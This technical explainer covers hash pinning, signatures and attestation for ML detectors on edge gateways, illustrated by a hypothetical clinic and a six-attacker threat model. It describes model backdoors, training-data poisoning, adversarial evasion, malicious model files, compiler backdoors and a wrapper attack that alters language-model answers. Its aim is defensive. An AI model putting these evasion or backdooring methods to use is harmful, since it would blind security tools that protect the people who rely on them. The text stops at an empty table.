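# Integrity pinning and attestation for machine-learning models in edge security software

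## How a model, an adapter and a gate work together on an edge device

Edge security software detects threats and acts on them directly on a gateway, a sensor or an endpoint such as a laptop. Much of it now depends on a machine-learning model, a file of learned numbers used to turn measurements of traffic or program behaviour into a score. Because the file is stored on the device, an intruder or a faulty update can replace it, and the software may keep running with the replacement. Integrity pinning means recording a fingerprint of the approved model in a protected place and checking the file against that fingerprint. Attestation gives another machine signed evidence, usually rooted in hardware, of what the device has loaded.

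The model only produces scores. A replaceable program, the adapter, feeds data to the model and submits decisions. (Machine-learning engineers also use "adapter" to mean a small set of add-on weights, which is a different thing.) Only the gate, a separate trusted component, can upload the adapter's output, meaning pass it to something that acts on it, such as a firewall table or a central server. This split is a design pattern, not a published standard, and engineers use different names for its parts.

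### Why the model sits on the device

Guidance on edge AI from the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security, a government agency, took effect on July 15, 2026. It lists the usual reasons for running AI at the edge: low latency, lower bandwidth use, more control over where data is kept, and service that continues when the connection is lost. *TinyMLOps* (2022), a survey of the practical problems of running models on small devices, gives much the same reasons.

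For network detection, the risk of losing the connection is a better reason to run detection locally than latency is, since an attack that floods a site's internet line also cuts the site off from any detector in the cloud. Latency matters less because a detector that works on summaries of traffic has to wait for the summary, often several seconds. The model itself adds little delay. *A Deployment-Aware Feasibility Framework for Machine Learning-Based IoT Intrusion Detection* (2026) cites a test on a Raspberry Pi 3 Model B+, a cheap single-board computer, in which a small neural network took 300 milliseconds per inference and tree-based models took less. Sending data to the cloud can also add little. The hybrid system in *Think Fast* (2025) runs its detection models on the gateway and sends a snapshot of under 1.2 kB to a cloud language model for interpretation, with latency below 1.5 seconds.

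Keeping raw traffic on site protects privacy only partially. In the design of *Cybersecurity in Edge Computing* (2026), only updates to the model's parameters leave the site. The paper describes this as preserving privacy completely, which overstates the benefit. *TinyMLOps* points out that someone who obtains a model's weights may be able to extract training data from them, and updates to those weights raise a similar worry. The Canadian agency tells operators that edge AI does not guarantee privacy.

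Developers have less control over a model on an edge device than over one in the cloud. A developer who runs a model in the cloud knows which model produced a result, but on a device in someone else's building, another person may have changed the model or its predictions.

### One detection, from packet to firewall

*A Deployment-Oriented Framework for Explainable AI-Assisted eBPF/XDP Mitigation at the IoT Edge* (Tolay, 2026) describes a typical path from packets to response on a Linux gateway, as a concept without measurements. The kernel, the core of the operating system, counts packets and passes summaries to ordinary programs, which compute features such as the connection rate or the number of distinct destinations. The model turns these features into a risk score. A policy controller then picks one of several pre-approved responses and updates a table that the kernel consults for later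 packets, so the first malicious packets get through. Tolay treats the score as a signal that never triggers a response by itself, so the policy controller largely acts as a gate.

A hypothetical but typical small clinic has one Linux gateway between its devices and the internet. The devices are the reception computers, a patient monitor called `monitor-01` and a waiting-room camera called `camera-02`. The camera normally connects only to the addresses of its recorder and a time server. One night, someone takes over the camera and uses it to scan the internet for other devices to attack.

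1. At 02:14 the process `capture`, which reads packet headers and ignores contents, records 340 connection attempts from the camera to 310 addresses within ten seconds.
2. The process `flowstats` turns those records into twelve features, in the order and scale that `features.json` prescribes.
3. The process `adapter`, which loaded `model.onnx` when it started, runs the model on the twelve numbers. The score is 0.87.
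4. The adapter compares the score with the 0.8 in `threshold.txt` and writes a request: slow `camera-02` to 256 kilobits per second for 600 seconds.
5. The process `gate` checks the request and, if it passes, adds an entry to the firewall's table. This is the upload. The adapter's account has no permission to change that table.
6. The firewall, which runs in the kernel, drops the camera's traffic above the limit until 02:24, when the entry expires by itself.

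In those ten minutes the camera can send at most 19.2 megabytes, compared with 1.5 gigabytes at an unrestricted 20 megabits per second. The adapter requests a short slowdown instead of a block because a false alarm then leaves the clinic with only a poor picture of an empty waiting room for ten minutes.

One more process, `updater`, installs new releases of the model. The files are these:

| File | Contents | Who can write to it |
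| --- | --- | --- |
| `model.onnx` | The trained model | `updater` |
| `features.json` | The twelve features, their order and scaling | `updater` |
| `threshold.txt` | The score above which the adapter makes a request | `updater` |
| `manifest.json` | Digests and version of the three files above, with the vendor's signature | `updater` |
| `vendor.pub` | The vendor's public key, for checking that signature | Nobody after installation |
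| `model.pin` | The approved digest of the model | `gate` |
| `request.key` | A secret key that the adapter and the gate share | `gate` |
| `devices.json` | Which address belongs to which device, and which devices are critical | The clinic's administrator |
| `limits.json` | The validated limits: actions, rates and durations that the gate may allow | The clinic's administrator |
| `decisions.log` | Each request and what became of it | `gate` |

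### Checksums, hashes, MACs and signatures

All the checks on these files and requests rest on a few ways of noticing that data has changed.

The simplest integrity check is an error-detecting checksum such as CRC32, which reduces a file to 32 bits. It catches accidental damage well, since a randomly garbled file has about one chance in 4.3 billion of keeping the same value. It is useless against a deliberate attacker, because anyone can compute it and its arithmetic is predictable. The standard test string `123456789` has the CRC32 value CBF43926, and changing the final 9 to an 8 gives BCF309B0. The bits that differ between these values form the pattern 77073096, which is the same for any file whose last character changes between 8 and 9. So an attacker who edits `threshold.txt` from 0.8 to 0.9, letting the camera's 0.87 pass as normal, can correct the checksum without reading the rest of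 the file. WEP, the first encryption scheme for Wi-Fi, relied on CRC32 to detect tampering, and attackers could flip chosen bits inside an encrypted packet and adjust the checksum to match.

A cryptographic hash such as SHA-256 removes the predictability. SHA-256 turns a file of any length into a 256-bit digest, and nobody knows a practical way to make a second file with the same digest. But anyone can compute the hash without a key, so an attacker who can overwrite both the model and the stored digest can hash a new model and store the result. For this reason, the US standards agency NIST recommends in Special Publication 800-175B against using a hash alone unless the risk of such a swap is very low. The digest helps only if it is stored where the attacker cannot write, which makes it a pin, or if a key protects it.

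A message authentication code, or MAC, uses a secret key. The adapter computes a tag from its request and `request.key`, then sends the request and tag to the gate. The gate uses the same key to compute a tag from the request it received, and checks that the two tags match. Someone who changes 600 seconds to 6,000 in transit cannot produce the matching tag without the key. HMAC, which builds the tag from a hash function, is the most common kind. NIST's *Message Authentication Codes* page also lists KMAC and CMAC as approved for general use.

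Verifying a MAC tag means recomputing it with the same key, so anyone who can verify a tag can also forge one. If the clinic gave `request.key` to a central server to audit requests, a valid tag would no longer prove that the adapter wrote the request, since the gate or the server could have computed it. Sharing a key between an adapter and a gate on one machine does little harm, because the clinic has to trust the gate anyway. But if a vendor protected its model releases with one MAC key across a fleet of 500 gateways, a thief who extracted the key from one gateway could approve a model for all of them.

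A digital signature uses two keys. The vendor signs `manifest.json` with a private key that never leaves its premises, and every gateway checks the signature with the public key in `vendor.pub`. The check tests whether the signature, file and public key match, without recreating the signature, so a thief who copies everything on the gateway can verify releases but cannot sign them. The thief could still replace `vendor.pub` with their own key. NIST therefore asks for public keys to be protected against change, though not against disclosure, which is the same storage problem as with the pin.

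Signatures are slower to compute than MACs but need far fewer keys. By NIST's count, 1,000 parties need 499,500 shared keys for MACs between every two parties, but only 1,000 key pairs for signing. A sensible gateway uses a signature once per release and a MAC on every request.

### What the clinic has to trust

The trusted computing base is the hardware and software whose failure would break the security claims. "Trusted" means that the clinic has to rely on these parts, whether or not they are well made, so they should be few and small enough for someone to examine.

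The contents of the trusted computing base depend on the claim being made. If the claim is that no request can slow `monitor-01`, the clinic relies on the processor, the start-up firmware, the kernel with its firewall, the gate, the files the gate reads and the administrator who edits them. The adapter and the model stay outside the base, because the gate would refuse a request to slow `monitor-01` even from a hostile adapter. If the claim is that every slowdown reflects the approved model's output, the adapter must be added, because it runs the model, unless other evidence shows what it ran. `capture` and `flowstats` must be added too, because false features produce false scores.

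Designs differ in which components they trust. Tolay lists nine trusted elements, including the kernel and the protection of the logs, and treats a fully compromised gateway as out of scope. Isidoro Román (2026), in *ML Defender (aRGus NDR)*, treats plugins as untrusted code and leaves the final blocking decision to the core program.

The gate also needs a rule for when a check fails or cannot run, for instance because `model.pin` is unreadable. It can fail closed, which means refusing the upload, or fail open, which means carrying on without the check. When the clinic's gate fails closed, it refuses only the upload, so all traffic keeps flowing, including the camera's. This protects the patient monitor from a bogus slowdown, but it also lets an attacker disable the defence and keep the camera at full speed by breaking the check. Failing open is worse here, because breaking the check would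 then let any request through, including one against the monitor. A gate that fails closed should at least raise an alarm. Tolay proposes a middle course for uncertain cases, in which the controller monitors, alerts or applies a narrow rate limit instead of blocking broadly.

### Four separate questions

It is easy to take a matching digest as proof that all is well. It settles one question out of four.

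The gate checks whether the model is the approved one by hashing `model.onnx` and comparing the result with `model.pin`. A match means that the file on disk was the approved model at the time of the check.

The model file on disk can match its pin even when that model is not running. For example, the adapter may have loaded a different file, or the model may have crashed while the adapter keeps sending the last score it obtained.

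A valid MAC does not prove that the approved model produced the score in a request, because the adapter holds the key and tags whatever it sends. A tampered adapter can run the approved model, get a score of 0.12 for the patient monitor, and submit a request that reports 0.87. A cryptographic proof can show that a given output came from an unmodified model. In 2022, *TinyMLOps* reported an overhead of about 5% of running time for small digit- and speech-recognition models, and described the method as extremely compute-intensive for large ones.

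The gate has to judge whether a decision is acceptable even when the answers to the other questions are all yes. The approved model, running properly, may flag the patient monitor because the monitor is downloading a large update. As *TinyMLOps* also notes, a prediction can be mistaken or an input forged even with perfect proof of origin. The gate can also judge acceptability without answers to the other questions. A hijacked adapter may request a ten-minute slowdown of the camera with no model involved, and the request is still acceptable because it is within limits and does almost no damage.

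### Official guidance for operators

The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security tells operators to treat models, policies, configuration files and agent logic as critical software by signing them, verifying the signatures before loading, and running only approved, signed models. In the clinic, this covers `threshold.txt` and `features.json` as well as the model. Small organisations should set alerts for version or hash changes. Security staff should collect model hashes and attestation results from each device, and a failed integrity check should trigger immediate action. Automatic responses such as isolation, rate limiting or a failsafe mode should work without the cloud.

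This advice is firmest on the first of the four questions. It partly addresses the second through monitoring, since an inference count that drops to zero shows that the model has stopped running. For the third, it recommends decision logs, but these record what the adapter submitted and cannot show where a decision came from. For the fourth, it recommends human approval of high-impact actions and fail-safes that do not depend on the AI. The agency does not specify which program should verify the signature. If the clinic uses the adapter for this, an untrusted program will be checking its own work.

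The guidance closes with an exercise on one real device, covering what the device decides alone, which inputs influence it, what happens if it fails or is compromised, and what fallback exists. The clinic's gateway can decide alone to slow a device for ten minutes. Its inputs include packet headers, which any device on the network can manipulate freely. If the gateway fails, it won't slow an attack, and if an intruder controls the gate, the patient monitor may lose its connection. The fallbacks are a nurse who can walk to the bedside and the firewall's fixed rules, which still apply when the model, the adapter and the gate are all switched off.

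## The attackers these checks are meant to stop

A threat model describes what an attacker can and cannot control. Someone who attacks the clinic's gateway may want to blind the detector, block legitimate traffic, send false reports or leak data. Very different attackers can share a goal, so sorting them by what they control is more useful.

| Attacker | What they control | At the clinic |
| --- | --- | --- |
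| 1, the sender | Traffic or content that reaches the detector | Any device on the network, such as the hijacked camera |
| 2, the file writer | The model's storage or download path | The `updater` account, or the connection to the vendor's server |
| 3, the bad adapter | The adapter, through an attack or a bug | The `adapter` process and `request.key` |
| 4, the administrator | Local administrator rights | The root account, which can change every file on the gateway |
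| 5, the kernel attacker | The kernel, or the boot chain that starts it | Everything that any process reads or writes |
| 6, the publisher | The vendor's release process or signing key | Nothing, until the gateway installs the next release |

**Attacker 1** is whoever took over `camera-02`. The scan that scored 0.87 reached 310 addresses in ten seconds. At three addresses every ten seconds, the same scan takes about 17 minutes and may well pass as normal, so the attacker could evade the detector without access to the gateway. The attacker could also put a reception computer's address on the packets, so that the gateway slows the wrong device. Tolay points out that two devices on the same local segment may exchange traffic that does not cross the gateway, so the camera might attack the patient monitor without being detected.

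**Attacker 2** uses the `updater` account to replace `model.onnx` with a model that gives every device a score of 0.05. This attacker can be an insider. *Sentry* (Gan and Ghodsi, 2025) cites an intern who sabotaged internal models at ByteDance, the company behind TikTok. Some model formats can also carry code that runs when a program loads the file. *On the (In)Security of Loading Machine Learning Models* (Digregorio, Di Gennaro and colleagues, 2025) reports six previously unknown flaws of this kind in loading methods that their makers promoted as secure. The clinic's ONNX format lowers the risk by allowing only a fixed set of operations, but a flaw in the program that reads the file could still give attacker 2 the capabilities of attacker 3.

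**Attacker 3** need not be malicious. If an update to the adapter swaps two of the twelve features, the approved model receives the wrong inputs and the gateway may slow the reception computers every morning. A hostile adapter with no network access can also leak data through ordinary-looking requests if the gate forwards them to the vendor's server. If the limits allow any whole number of seconds from 1 to 600, each request's duration can encode about 9 bits, so 1,000 requests can carry more than a kilobyte, which is enough for a list of the clinic's devices.

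**Attacker 4** has stolen the root password. They can write a new digest into `model.pin` or read `request.key`, but they hardly need to, since they can cut off `monitor-01` by editing the firewall's table directly. On many Linux systems they can also load code into the kernel, which makes them attacker 5 as well.

**Attacker 5** can send false reports that no program on the gateway can show to be false. An altered kernel could return the approved bytes when the gate hashes `model.onnx` but a different file when the adapter loads it. The digest would match and the log would look normal, but the detector would miss attacks.

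**Attacker 6** may be a dishonest employee of the vendor or someone who has stolen its private key. Either can sign a model that always scores one kind of camera as normal, and all of the vendor's gateways will accept it. Ali and Case (2026), in *I Don't Care How You Hide It, I Care What You Do*, scanned 105,000 models on the public library Hugging Face and found 41 malicious ones. One of them gave its author remote control of the victim's machine, and people had downloaded it 108 times in the three days before the scan caught it. Those downloads would all have matched a digest recorded from that upload.

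### What published designs leave out

*Modelstamp* (Dhekne, 2026) describes a Python library that checks a saved model against a recorded digest before loading it. Its threat model covers people who change the model file, its manifest or both after approval, which is attacker 2. It excludes anyone who can alter the checking code, extract its keys or change its results. Because a Python library runs inside the program that calls it, which at the clinic would be the adapter, attacker 3 would also be out of scope.

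Even attacker 2 has some room left. Dhekne ran eight scenarios, and the library behaved as predicted in all of them, rejecting four changes and accepting four. It accepted:

- a model replaced together with its unsigned manifest
- edited descriptions in an unsigned manifest
- a forgery by someone who held the shared key
- an old signed release put back in place of the current one

Dhekne counts these as known limits rather than failures, which is fair, since neither a hash nor a MAC shows how recent a file is. But an attacker who knows a weakness in last year's model could swap that model back in without forging anything.

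Gan and Ghodsi's system checks signatures as a model enters the memory of a graphics processor. They assume that an attacker may tamper with the model at any earlier point, whether on its way to or from a public library, in the library itself, or on the user's disk. Of these designs, theirs covers attacker 2 most broadly. They also assume that publishers and users run the signing and checking securely and that the public-key system is sound. They suggest that secure enclaves, which are protected areas inside the processor, could reduce the need for the assumption about users.

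Tolay instead starts with attacker 1. Its threat model includes slow attacks that stay under fixed thresholds, and attempts to exhaust the gateway's memory, its log space or the administrator's attention. It excludes root access, a stolen administrator account, a malicious kernel module and an attacker who controls the policy controller. Tolay does not list the detector as a trusted part, so the limits on automatic responses also contain some of the damage from attacker 3. Tolay also calls for local tests of every model update, which might catch a bad file from attacker 2 or 6.

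Only Ali and Case treat attacker 6 as the main opponent. Their tool, ModelShield, runs a model and monitors its requests to the operating system. They assume the attacker starts without root or kernel access, and they exclude tampering by an attacker who gains it later.

| Design | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Dhekne | Outside | Mostly covered | Outside, if the adapter runs the check | Outside | Outside | Outside |
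| Gan and Ghodsi | Outside | Covered until loading | Outside | Outside | Outside | Outside |
| Tolay | Covered in part | Covered in part | Covered in part | Outside | Outside | Covered in part |
| Ali and Case | Outside | Outside | Outside | Outside | Outside | Covered if the model runs harmful code |

### How sound is the kernel?

All four designs put attackers 4 and 5 out of scope. That is reasonable only if the other attackers cannot easily become them. At the clinic, the kernel stops the adapter from changing the firewall's table because the adapter lacks permission. But a local privilege escalation flaw, often in the kernel itself, lets an ordinary account gain root rights. A hostile adapter with a working exploit for such a flaw can bypass the gate.

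Linux has always had such flaws. Their price partly protected a small clinic, because an expert might need weeks to find one and could sell it for a lot of money. The hacking contest Pwn2Own has paid $20,000 for a Linux kernel exploit of this kind, and another contest, TyphoonPWN, has paid $70,000.

AI has cut that price sharply. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's upcoming AI model built 948 working Linux root exploits* (2026), OpenAI ran a team of AI agents against the latest kernel in mid-October 2026. One group picked out the roughly 7% of the code that ordinary users can reach and that matters for security. A second group found 2,308 possible bugs there within 12 hours, and a third reproduced 1,724 of them. The last group attacked machines with the standard protections of a common Linux distribution switched on, and produced working root exploits for 948 distinct flaws at about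 $1,280 each. ITPro's *OpenAI says its new cyber-focused AI model found thousands of Linux kernel vulnerabilities* identifies the model as GPT-6 Cyber, which OpenAI unveiled on November 5.

Hardening the kernel helps less than one might hope. OpenAI also tried its agents on a hardened kernel with fewer exposed parts, and they produced 21 root exploits for $32,936, or only about $1,570 each. That is far fewer exploits, but OpenAI spent far less.

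Flaws take longer to fix than to find. When OpenAI finished its scan and manual analysis after ten days, the kernel's maintainers had patched the main source for 61 of the 948 flaws, were preparing patches for 43 more, and were publicly discussing another 299. More than half had not reached any of these stages. Each patch then has to reach every distribution. The Hacker News' *Researcher Says AI Helped Develop Linux Traffic-Control Race Into Root Exploit* (2026) describes a flaw that the maintainers fixed on June 1. Eight weeks later, the full exploit code was public and patching across distributions was still uneven.

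Old gateways are in a worse position. Linux Journal's *AI Uncovers a 15-Year-Old Linux Kernel Root Vulnerability Hidden Since 2011* describes GhostLock, a flaw that gives an ordinary user root rights in about five seconds, with a 97% success rate on vulnerable systems. The flaw is in a mechanism programs use to coordinate access to shared memory, so an administrator can't simply switch that mechanism off. A gateway that a vendor stopped updating in 2020 will have this flaw for as long as it runs.

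Raw vulnerability counts somewhat overstate the danger. Each Linux release now fixes nearly 2,000 catalogued vulnerabilities, up from about 500, but Tom's Hardware's *Linux kernel nears record 2,000 vulnerabilities per release* attributes the rise mainly to more searching, and many of the finds are minor bugs in obscure drivers. There is also some good news for gateways like Tolay's, which enforce their decisions through the kernel's BPF subsystem. In Tom's Hardware's *Linus Torvalds says that AI fixes drove most of the progress*, the BPF maintainer says that AI-written fixes there now outnumber reports, though Linux creator Torvalds thinks most other areas have not reached that point.

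OpenAI's researchers conclude that, for a well-resourced attacker, a low-privileged account on an unpatched system is "functionally equivalent to root access". The adapter's account fits this description.

There are still good reasons to leave kernel compromise out of scope. Every check on the gateway runs on top of the kernel, so a designer who doesn't trust the kernel must move the check to a separate chip, a separate virtual machine or another computer. Attestation only partly solves this problem. It can show that the gateway started an approved kernel, but the evidence is the same if that kernel has an unknown flaw, which an attacker can exploit after startup. The checks therefore can't guarantee protection against attacker 5.

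The checks are still useful despite this limit. Nearly all of the exploits above are local, so the attacker must already be running code on the gateway, and checking a model before loading it removes one way of getting there. An adapter with a bug will send bad requests, but it won't break into the kernel. Some exploits don't require the attacker to be running code on the machine already. Anthropic reports that its model Mythos Preview wrote one that runs code remotely through the file-sharing service of FreeBSD, another operating system. On a machine with a flaw like that, attacker 1 could skip the steps in between.

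The assumption of a trusted kernel now holds only under certain conditions, and a designer who relies on it should state them: how soon patches arrive, which kernel features the adapter can reach, and what else separates the adapter from the gate. The exploit reported by The Hacker News needs unprivileged user namespaces, a kernel feature that a gateway may be able to do without. OpenAI recommends isolation tools such as gVisor and Firecracker. Firecracker runs a program in a small virtual machine with its own kernel, so a hostile adapter that compromised that kernel would still have to break out of the virtual machine. If the clinic's gateway has gone a year without patches, its owner should treat attacker 3 as attacker 5.

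### Attacks that leave the digest unchanged

Some attacks succeed even when the kernel is perfect and nobody changes the model file after it is pinned. The digest depends only on the file: *d = H(W)*, where *W* is the model and *H* is the hash function. The score also depends on the features *x* that the model receives: *s = f(W, x)*. An attacker who changes *x* can therefore change the score without changing *d*. An attacker who corrupts *W* before anyone computes the pin also gets a match, because the approved digest is that of the corrupted model.

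Evasion means changing *x* to escape detection. A standard method, the fast gradient sign method, finds which direction increases the model's error for each feature and moves the feature a small step *ε* that way. Suppose the clinic's model were logistic, so that it adds up weighted features and converts the total to a score between 0 and 1. A score of 0.87 corresponds to a total of 1.90, and the threshold of 0.8 to a total of 1.39, so the attacker has to lower the total by 0.51. Moving every feature by *ε* lowers the total by *ε* times the sum of the weights' absolute values. If that sum is 6, a step of about 0.09 on each scaled feature is enough. Anyone who can read `model.onnx` can do this calculation, because a pin protects the file only against changes.

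Real traffic is more constrained than a list of feature values. A camera cannot contact 310 addresses with fewer than 310 packets, and a scan altered to evade detection must still work as a scan. *Detecting Adversarial Evasion Attacks Against Autoencoder-Based Network Intrusion Detection Systems* (2026) notes that attacks on the features alone often assume traffic that may not be possible in practice. This objection is now weaker, because *Targeted Adversarial Traffic Generation* (2026) describes an attack on detectors for networks of small connected devices that needs no access to the model's internals. It produced valid traffic that evaded the detector with high probability while the underlying attack still worked. The paper also proposes a separate filter that caught most, but not all, of this traffic.

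The gate does not protect against evasion, because a detector that misses an attack makes no request for the gate to refuse.

An attacker who corrupts the model before approval usually plants a backdoor. *Detecting and Eliminating Neural Network Backdoors Through Active Paths* (2026) defines the attacker's aim as a model that matches a clean one on ordinary data but gives the attacker's chosen answer whenever a trigger is present. For the clinic's detector, the trigger might be a particular time gap between packets. A hijacked camera that sends packets at that interval would get a score of 0.05 whatever else it does.

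*Analyzing and Mitigating Poisoning Attacks on Flow-Based Intrusion Detection* (2026) reports that changing 0.001% of the training data, or 50 records in five million, was enough to poison a model. Changing a single feature worked reliably, especially a timing feature, and did not worsen the model's results on clean data. The experiments used one dataset and one family of models, so the figure may not carry over to other detectors. The attacker may not need to be inside the vendor. If the vendor retrains its model on traffic from customers' networks, attacker 1 can send the poisoned records, and an honest vendor will sign the resulting model.

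Dhekne says that a model which was malicious when its digest was recorded will still pass. ModelShield would probably miss it too, because a detector that gives a low score makes no suspicious requests to the operating system. The better place to check for a backdoor is at the vendor, before signing. The poisoning study compares the suspect model with a simpler copy trained to imitate it, looking for features to which they respond differently. It also tries fine-pruning, which removes parts of the network and retrains the rest. This made the backdoors much less effective, but it isn't guaranteed to remove them completely. Once the vendor signs a backdoored model and the clinic pins it, the pin also protects the backdoor, because the gate will reject a clean replacement until someone approves a new digest.

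## Pinning a model's hash: what is covered and where the pin is kept

Checking a pin is trivial because it only requires comparing two 256-bit numbers. Mistakes happen when people hash too few files or keep the approved digest where an attacker can change it.

### The procedure

On the clinic's gateway, pinning works like this:

1. Someone at the vendor or the clinic tests one particular `model.onnx` and approves it.
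2. On the machine where the tests ran, they compute the file's SHA-256 digest.
3. The administrator gives the digest to the gate, which stores it in `model.pin`.
4. Whenever the adapter starts, the gate reads `model.onnx` as plain bytes, without interpreting them.
5. The gate computes the SHA-256 digest of those bytes.
6. It compares all 64 hexadecimal characters with the pin.
7. If they match, the gate hands the bytes to the adapter, which parses them into a working model. If they differ, the gate refuses and raises an alarm.

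In pseudocode, steps 4 to 7 are:

```
at every start of the adapter:
    pin  = read_text("model.pin")      # only the gate can write here
    data = read_bytes("model.onnx")    # nothing interprets these bytes yet
    if sha256(data) != pin:
        write_log("model refused")
        raise_alarm()
        stop                           # fail closed
    adapter.load(data)                 # parsing begins here
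```

If the administrator hashes the copy already on the gateway, the pin will match that copy even if an attacker has replaced the model. Comparing only part of the digest is also risky. Eight characters hold 32 bits, so an attacker who varies unused bytes in a malicious model needs about 4.3 billion attempts to match them, which takes an ordinary computer less than an hour. The gate passes the same bytes it hashed to the adapter, because someone could swap the file before a second read.

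Hashing takes little time. Dhekne timed the Modelstamp library at 0.032 seconds for a 10 MiB file and 3.334 seconds for a 1 GiB file. The files were already cached in memory, so a first read from a slow memory card would take longer. But a detector that uses twelve features is usually far smaller than 10 MiB, and the gate hashes it only when the adapter starts.

### Why the check comes before parsing

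Parsing, or deserialization, turns the bytes of a file into a working model in memory. In several common formats, this step can run code. A file in pickle, Python's built-in format for saving objects, contains instructions for rebuilding an object, which can call almost any function on the machine. If the adapter parsed such a file before checking its digest, the attacker's code would already have run and could have changed the result.

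Digregorio and colleagues compared the formats of five popular frameworks. Pickle files and TensorFlow's SavedModel format can run arbitrary code by design, while XGBoost's JSON format stores no executable code. Keras has a "safe mode" that is supposed to block hidden code, but the researchers bypassed it. In one attack, they edited a Keras model's configuration to list `subprocess.run`, a Python function that starts other programs, as a network layer. Keras called the function while building the model. In another, they used an older file format for which Keras silently ignored the safe-mode setting. Keras has since fixed both flaws, but Google's security team told the researchers that it does not treat safe mode as a security boundary.

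A digest check ensures that only the approved file reaches the parser, which keeps attacker 2 from exploiting a parser flaw but does not fix the flaw. The manifest should also be checked before it is parsed, but Modelstamp computes its MAC over a re-sorted copy of the manifest's contents, so it has to parse the manifest first. A MAC or signature over the raw bytes would avoid this.

### What the pin has to cover

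At the clinic, `model.pin` holds only the digest of `model.onnx`. Suppose attacker 2 leaves the model alone and changes `threshold.txt` from 0.8 to 1.0. The model's scores never exceed 1, so none can be above the threshold. The hijacked camera still scores 0.87, but the adapter makes no request about it or any other device. This two-character change switches detection off even though the model still matches its pin and produces correct scores.

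Editing `features.json` can do similar damage less visibly. In the earlier example of a logistic model, the camera's weighted features add up to 1.90, for a score of 0.87. If the scaled connection rate is 0.9 with a weight of 2.0, and the scaled packet size is 0.1 with a weight of −1.5, together they contribute 1.65 to that total. Swapping the two features in the file changes their contribution to 2.0 × 0.1 − 1.5 × 0.9 = −1.15, which lowers the total to −0.90 and the score to 0.29. A detector with several classes also needs a list of labels, and an attacker who swaps "scan" and "normal" there makes every scan look harmless.

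*Embedded Machine Learning for Microcontroller-Class Edge Devices* (Darvishi, 2026) treats the rules applied after the model as part of the model's specification. In one example, a motion sensor's classifier scores a left-right gesture at 0.9143. The score has no effect until a rule, such as acting on anything above 0.5, turns it into an action. Darvishi recommends testing these rules and versioning them with the model.

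A model's results also depend on the software that runs it. *Predictive Rolling-Horizon Optimization for Commitment-Aware Model-Parallel Inference under Spatio-Temporal Edge Dynamics* (2026) reports tests on Raspberry Pi computers in which accuracy shifted by up to 3.44 percentage points after conversion to ONNX. *Edge AI Deployment Beyond Models* (2026) cites an experiment in which 14–17% of images were classified differently on different mobile devices, with much of the difference due to image compression and processing. Such differences are less likely with the clinic's twelve numbers than with photographs.

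Deliberate changes are worse than accidental ones. *Your Compiler is Backdooring Your Model* (2025) describes models that behave normally until a compiler translates them for particular hardware. In the experiments, a hidden trigger then worked every time. *(A)iSpy* (2026) describes an attack in which malicious code in the software that runs the model changes the result after the model has computed it, leaving the model itself unchanged.

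The approved record should therefore include the runtime, preferably as digests of its program files, because a malicious runtime can report a false version number. Modelstamp records only version numbers. In 14 test cases, it reported every relevant change, such as an update of the scikit-learn library from 1.5.1 to 1.5.2, and ignored unrelated changes, even six at once. Dhekne did not test it with ONNX. By default, Modelstamp only warns about a version mismatch and then loads the model.

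The pinned hash must also be the hash of the file that the device runs. Vendors often shrink a model for small devices by quantization, which stores its weights with fewer bits. Liu and Tsai (2026), in *What You Sign Is Not What You Run*, examined 198 of the most downloaded repositories of quantized language models on Hugging Face. None included enough information about the conversion for an outsider to repeat it bit for bit, so a signature on the original weights is weak evidence of what is in the quantized file. The obstacle was mostly missing information, because when Liu and Tsai supplied two undisclosed settings for four of the repositories, they rebuilt seven of eight files exactly. A vendor can avoid the problem by running its final tests on the file it ships and hashing that file.

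The easiest way to cover everything is to pin a manifest. The clinic's `manifest.json` already lists the digests of the model, the features and the threshold. If the gate also pins the manifest's digest and checks each file against the manifest, changing one character in `threshold.txt` triggers a refusal. CoSAI's *Signing ML Artifacts* (2025), a paper from an industry coalition on AI security, recommends a single signed manifest because separate signatures on many files complicate verification and can become inconsistent.

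Pinning the threshold means the administrator can no longer raise it to 0.85 after a week of false alarms without a new approval. A clinic that wants to allow such changes could keep the threshold in a file that only the administrator can write, and have the gate enforce an allowed range.

### Hashing the program around the model

In *Conjunctive Poisoning in AI Supply-Chain Applications*, Arif, Lou and Zheng (2026) demonstrated the same gap on language models and models that also take images. In place of the adapter, they used a wrapper, a script that builds the model's prompt and edits its answer using a settings file. They left 15 models unchanged and hid a marker in the wrapper. When the marker and the wrapper's hash matched values in the settings file, the wrapper altered the finished answer, for example by adding a banner.

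In the main test of five models, the alteration got through in 91% to 100% of cases. When the models were signed but the wrapper and settings were not, it still got through in 75% to 82%. Signing the wrapper and settings too would block the attack if the signer is honest and the application verifies everything before running.

The defence hashes the wrapper at run time, compares the result with a trusted reference and logs the hash with each answer. In tests, it stopped the modified wrappers and added less than 0.5% to the response time. It can't detect a reference that was malicious from the start.

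Their hashing method is also weak because it first strips the spaces at the start of each line, to tolerate harmless edits. In Python, those spaces determine which lines an `if` statement controls, so an attacker could move a line out of an `if` block without changing the digest. The clinic's gate should hash the adapter's files exactly as they are. That would catch a replaced adapter, but not one that an attacker has taken over while it is running.

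### Where to keep the pin

Modelstamp keeps its manifest beside the model, which makes the two easy to copy or replace together, so an unsigned replacement pair passed verification in Dhekne's tests. But the library rejected a changed model with its old manifest, and an unchanged model whose recorded digest someone had edited. A pin beside the model therefore catches accidental damage and tampering that changes only one of the two files.

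Adding a MAC to the manifest helps only if the checking program requires one, because otherwise an attacker could delete it. With a trusted key configured, Modelstamp rejected an unsigned pair that replaced a signed one. It also rejected a pair whose MAC was made with the wrong key. Anyone who holds the shared key can still approve a new model.

A developer can instead compile the digest into the gate's program. The `updater` account then can't change the digest unless it can replace the gate. But every new model requires a new version of the gate, and the gate should change as rarely as possible. The clinic's `model.pin`, a file that only the gate can write, gives similar protection without this drawback. Compiling the digest into the adapter gives little protection, since attacker 3 controls the adapter.

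The clinic can store a signed manifest anywhere, even beside the model, because attacker 2 can't produce the vendor's signature. Signing suits a vendor with hundreds of gateways because it doesn't have to set a pin on each one. The gate still has to protect `vendor.pub`, and signatures on old releases remain valid.

The pin is hardest to change when it is kept in protected hardware. A TPM, a small security chip found in many computers, can store a 32-byte digest and block changes to it without separate authorisation, even by root. But the comparison still runs as ordinary software, which attackers 4 and 5 can replace or feed false data. The hardware helps against them only if it also does the checking or gives another machine evidence of what the gateway has loaded.

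The table assumes that the gate makes the comparison. "Holds" means the attacker can't get a changed model file accepted, although attacker 3 can still ignore the approved model and invent scores.

| Place of the pin | 2, the file writer | 3, the bad adapter | 4 and 5, administrator and kernel | 6, the publisher |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
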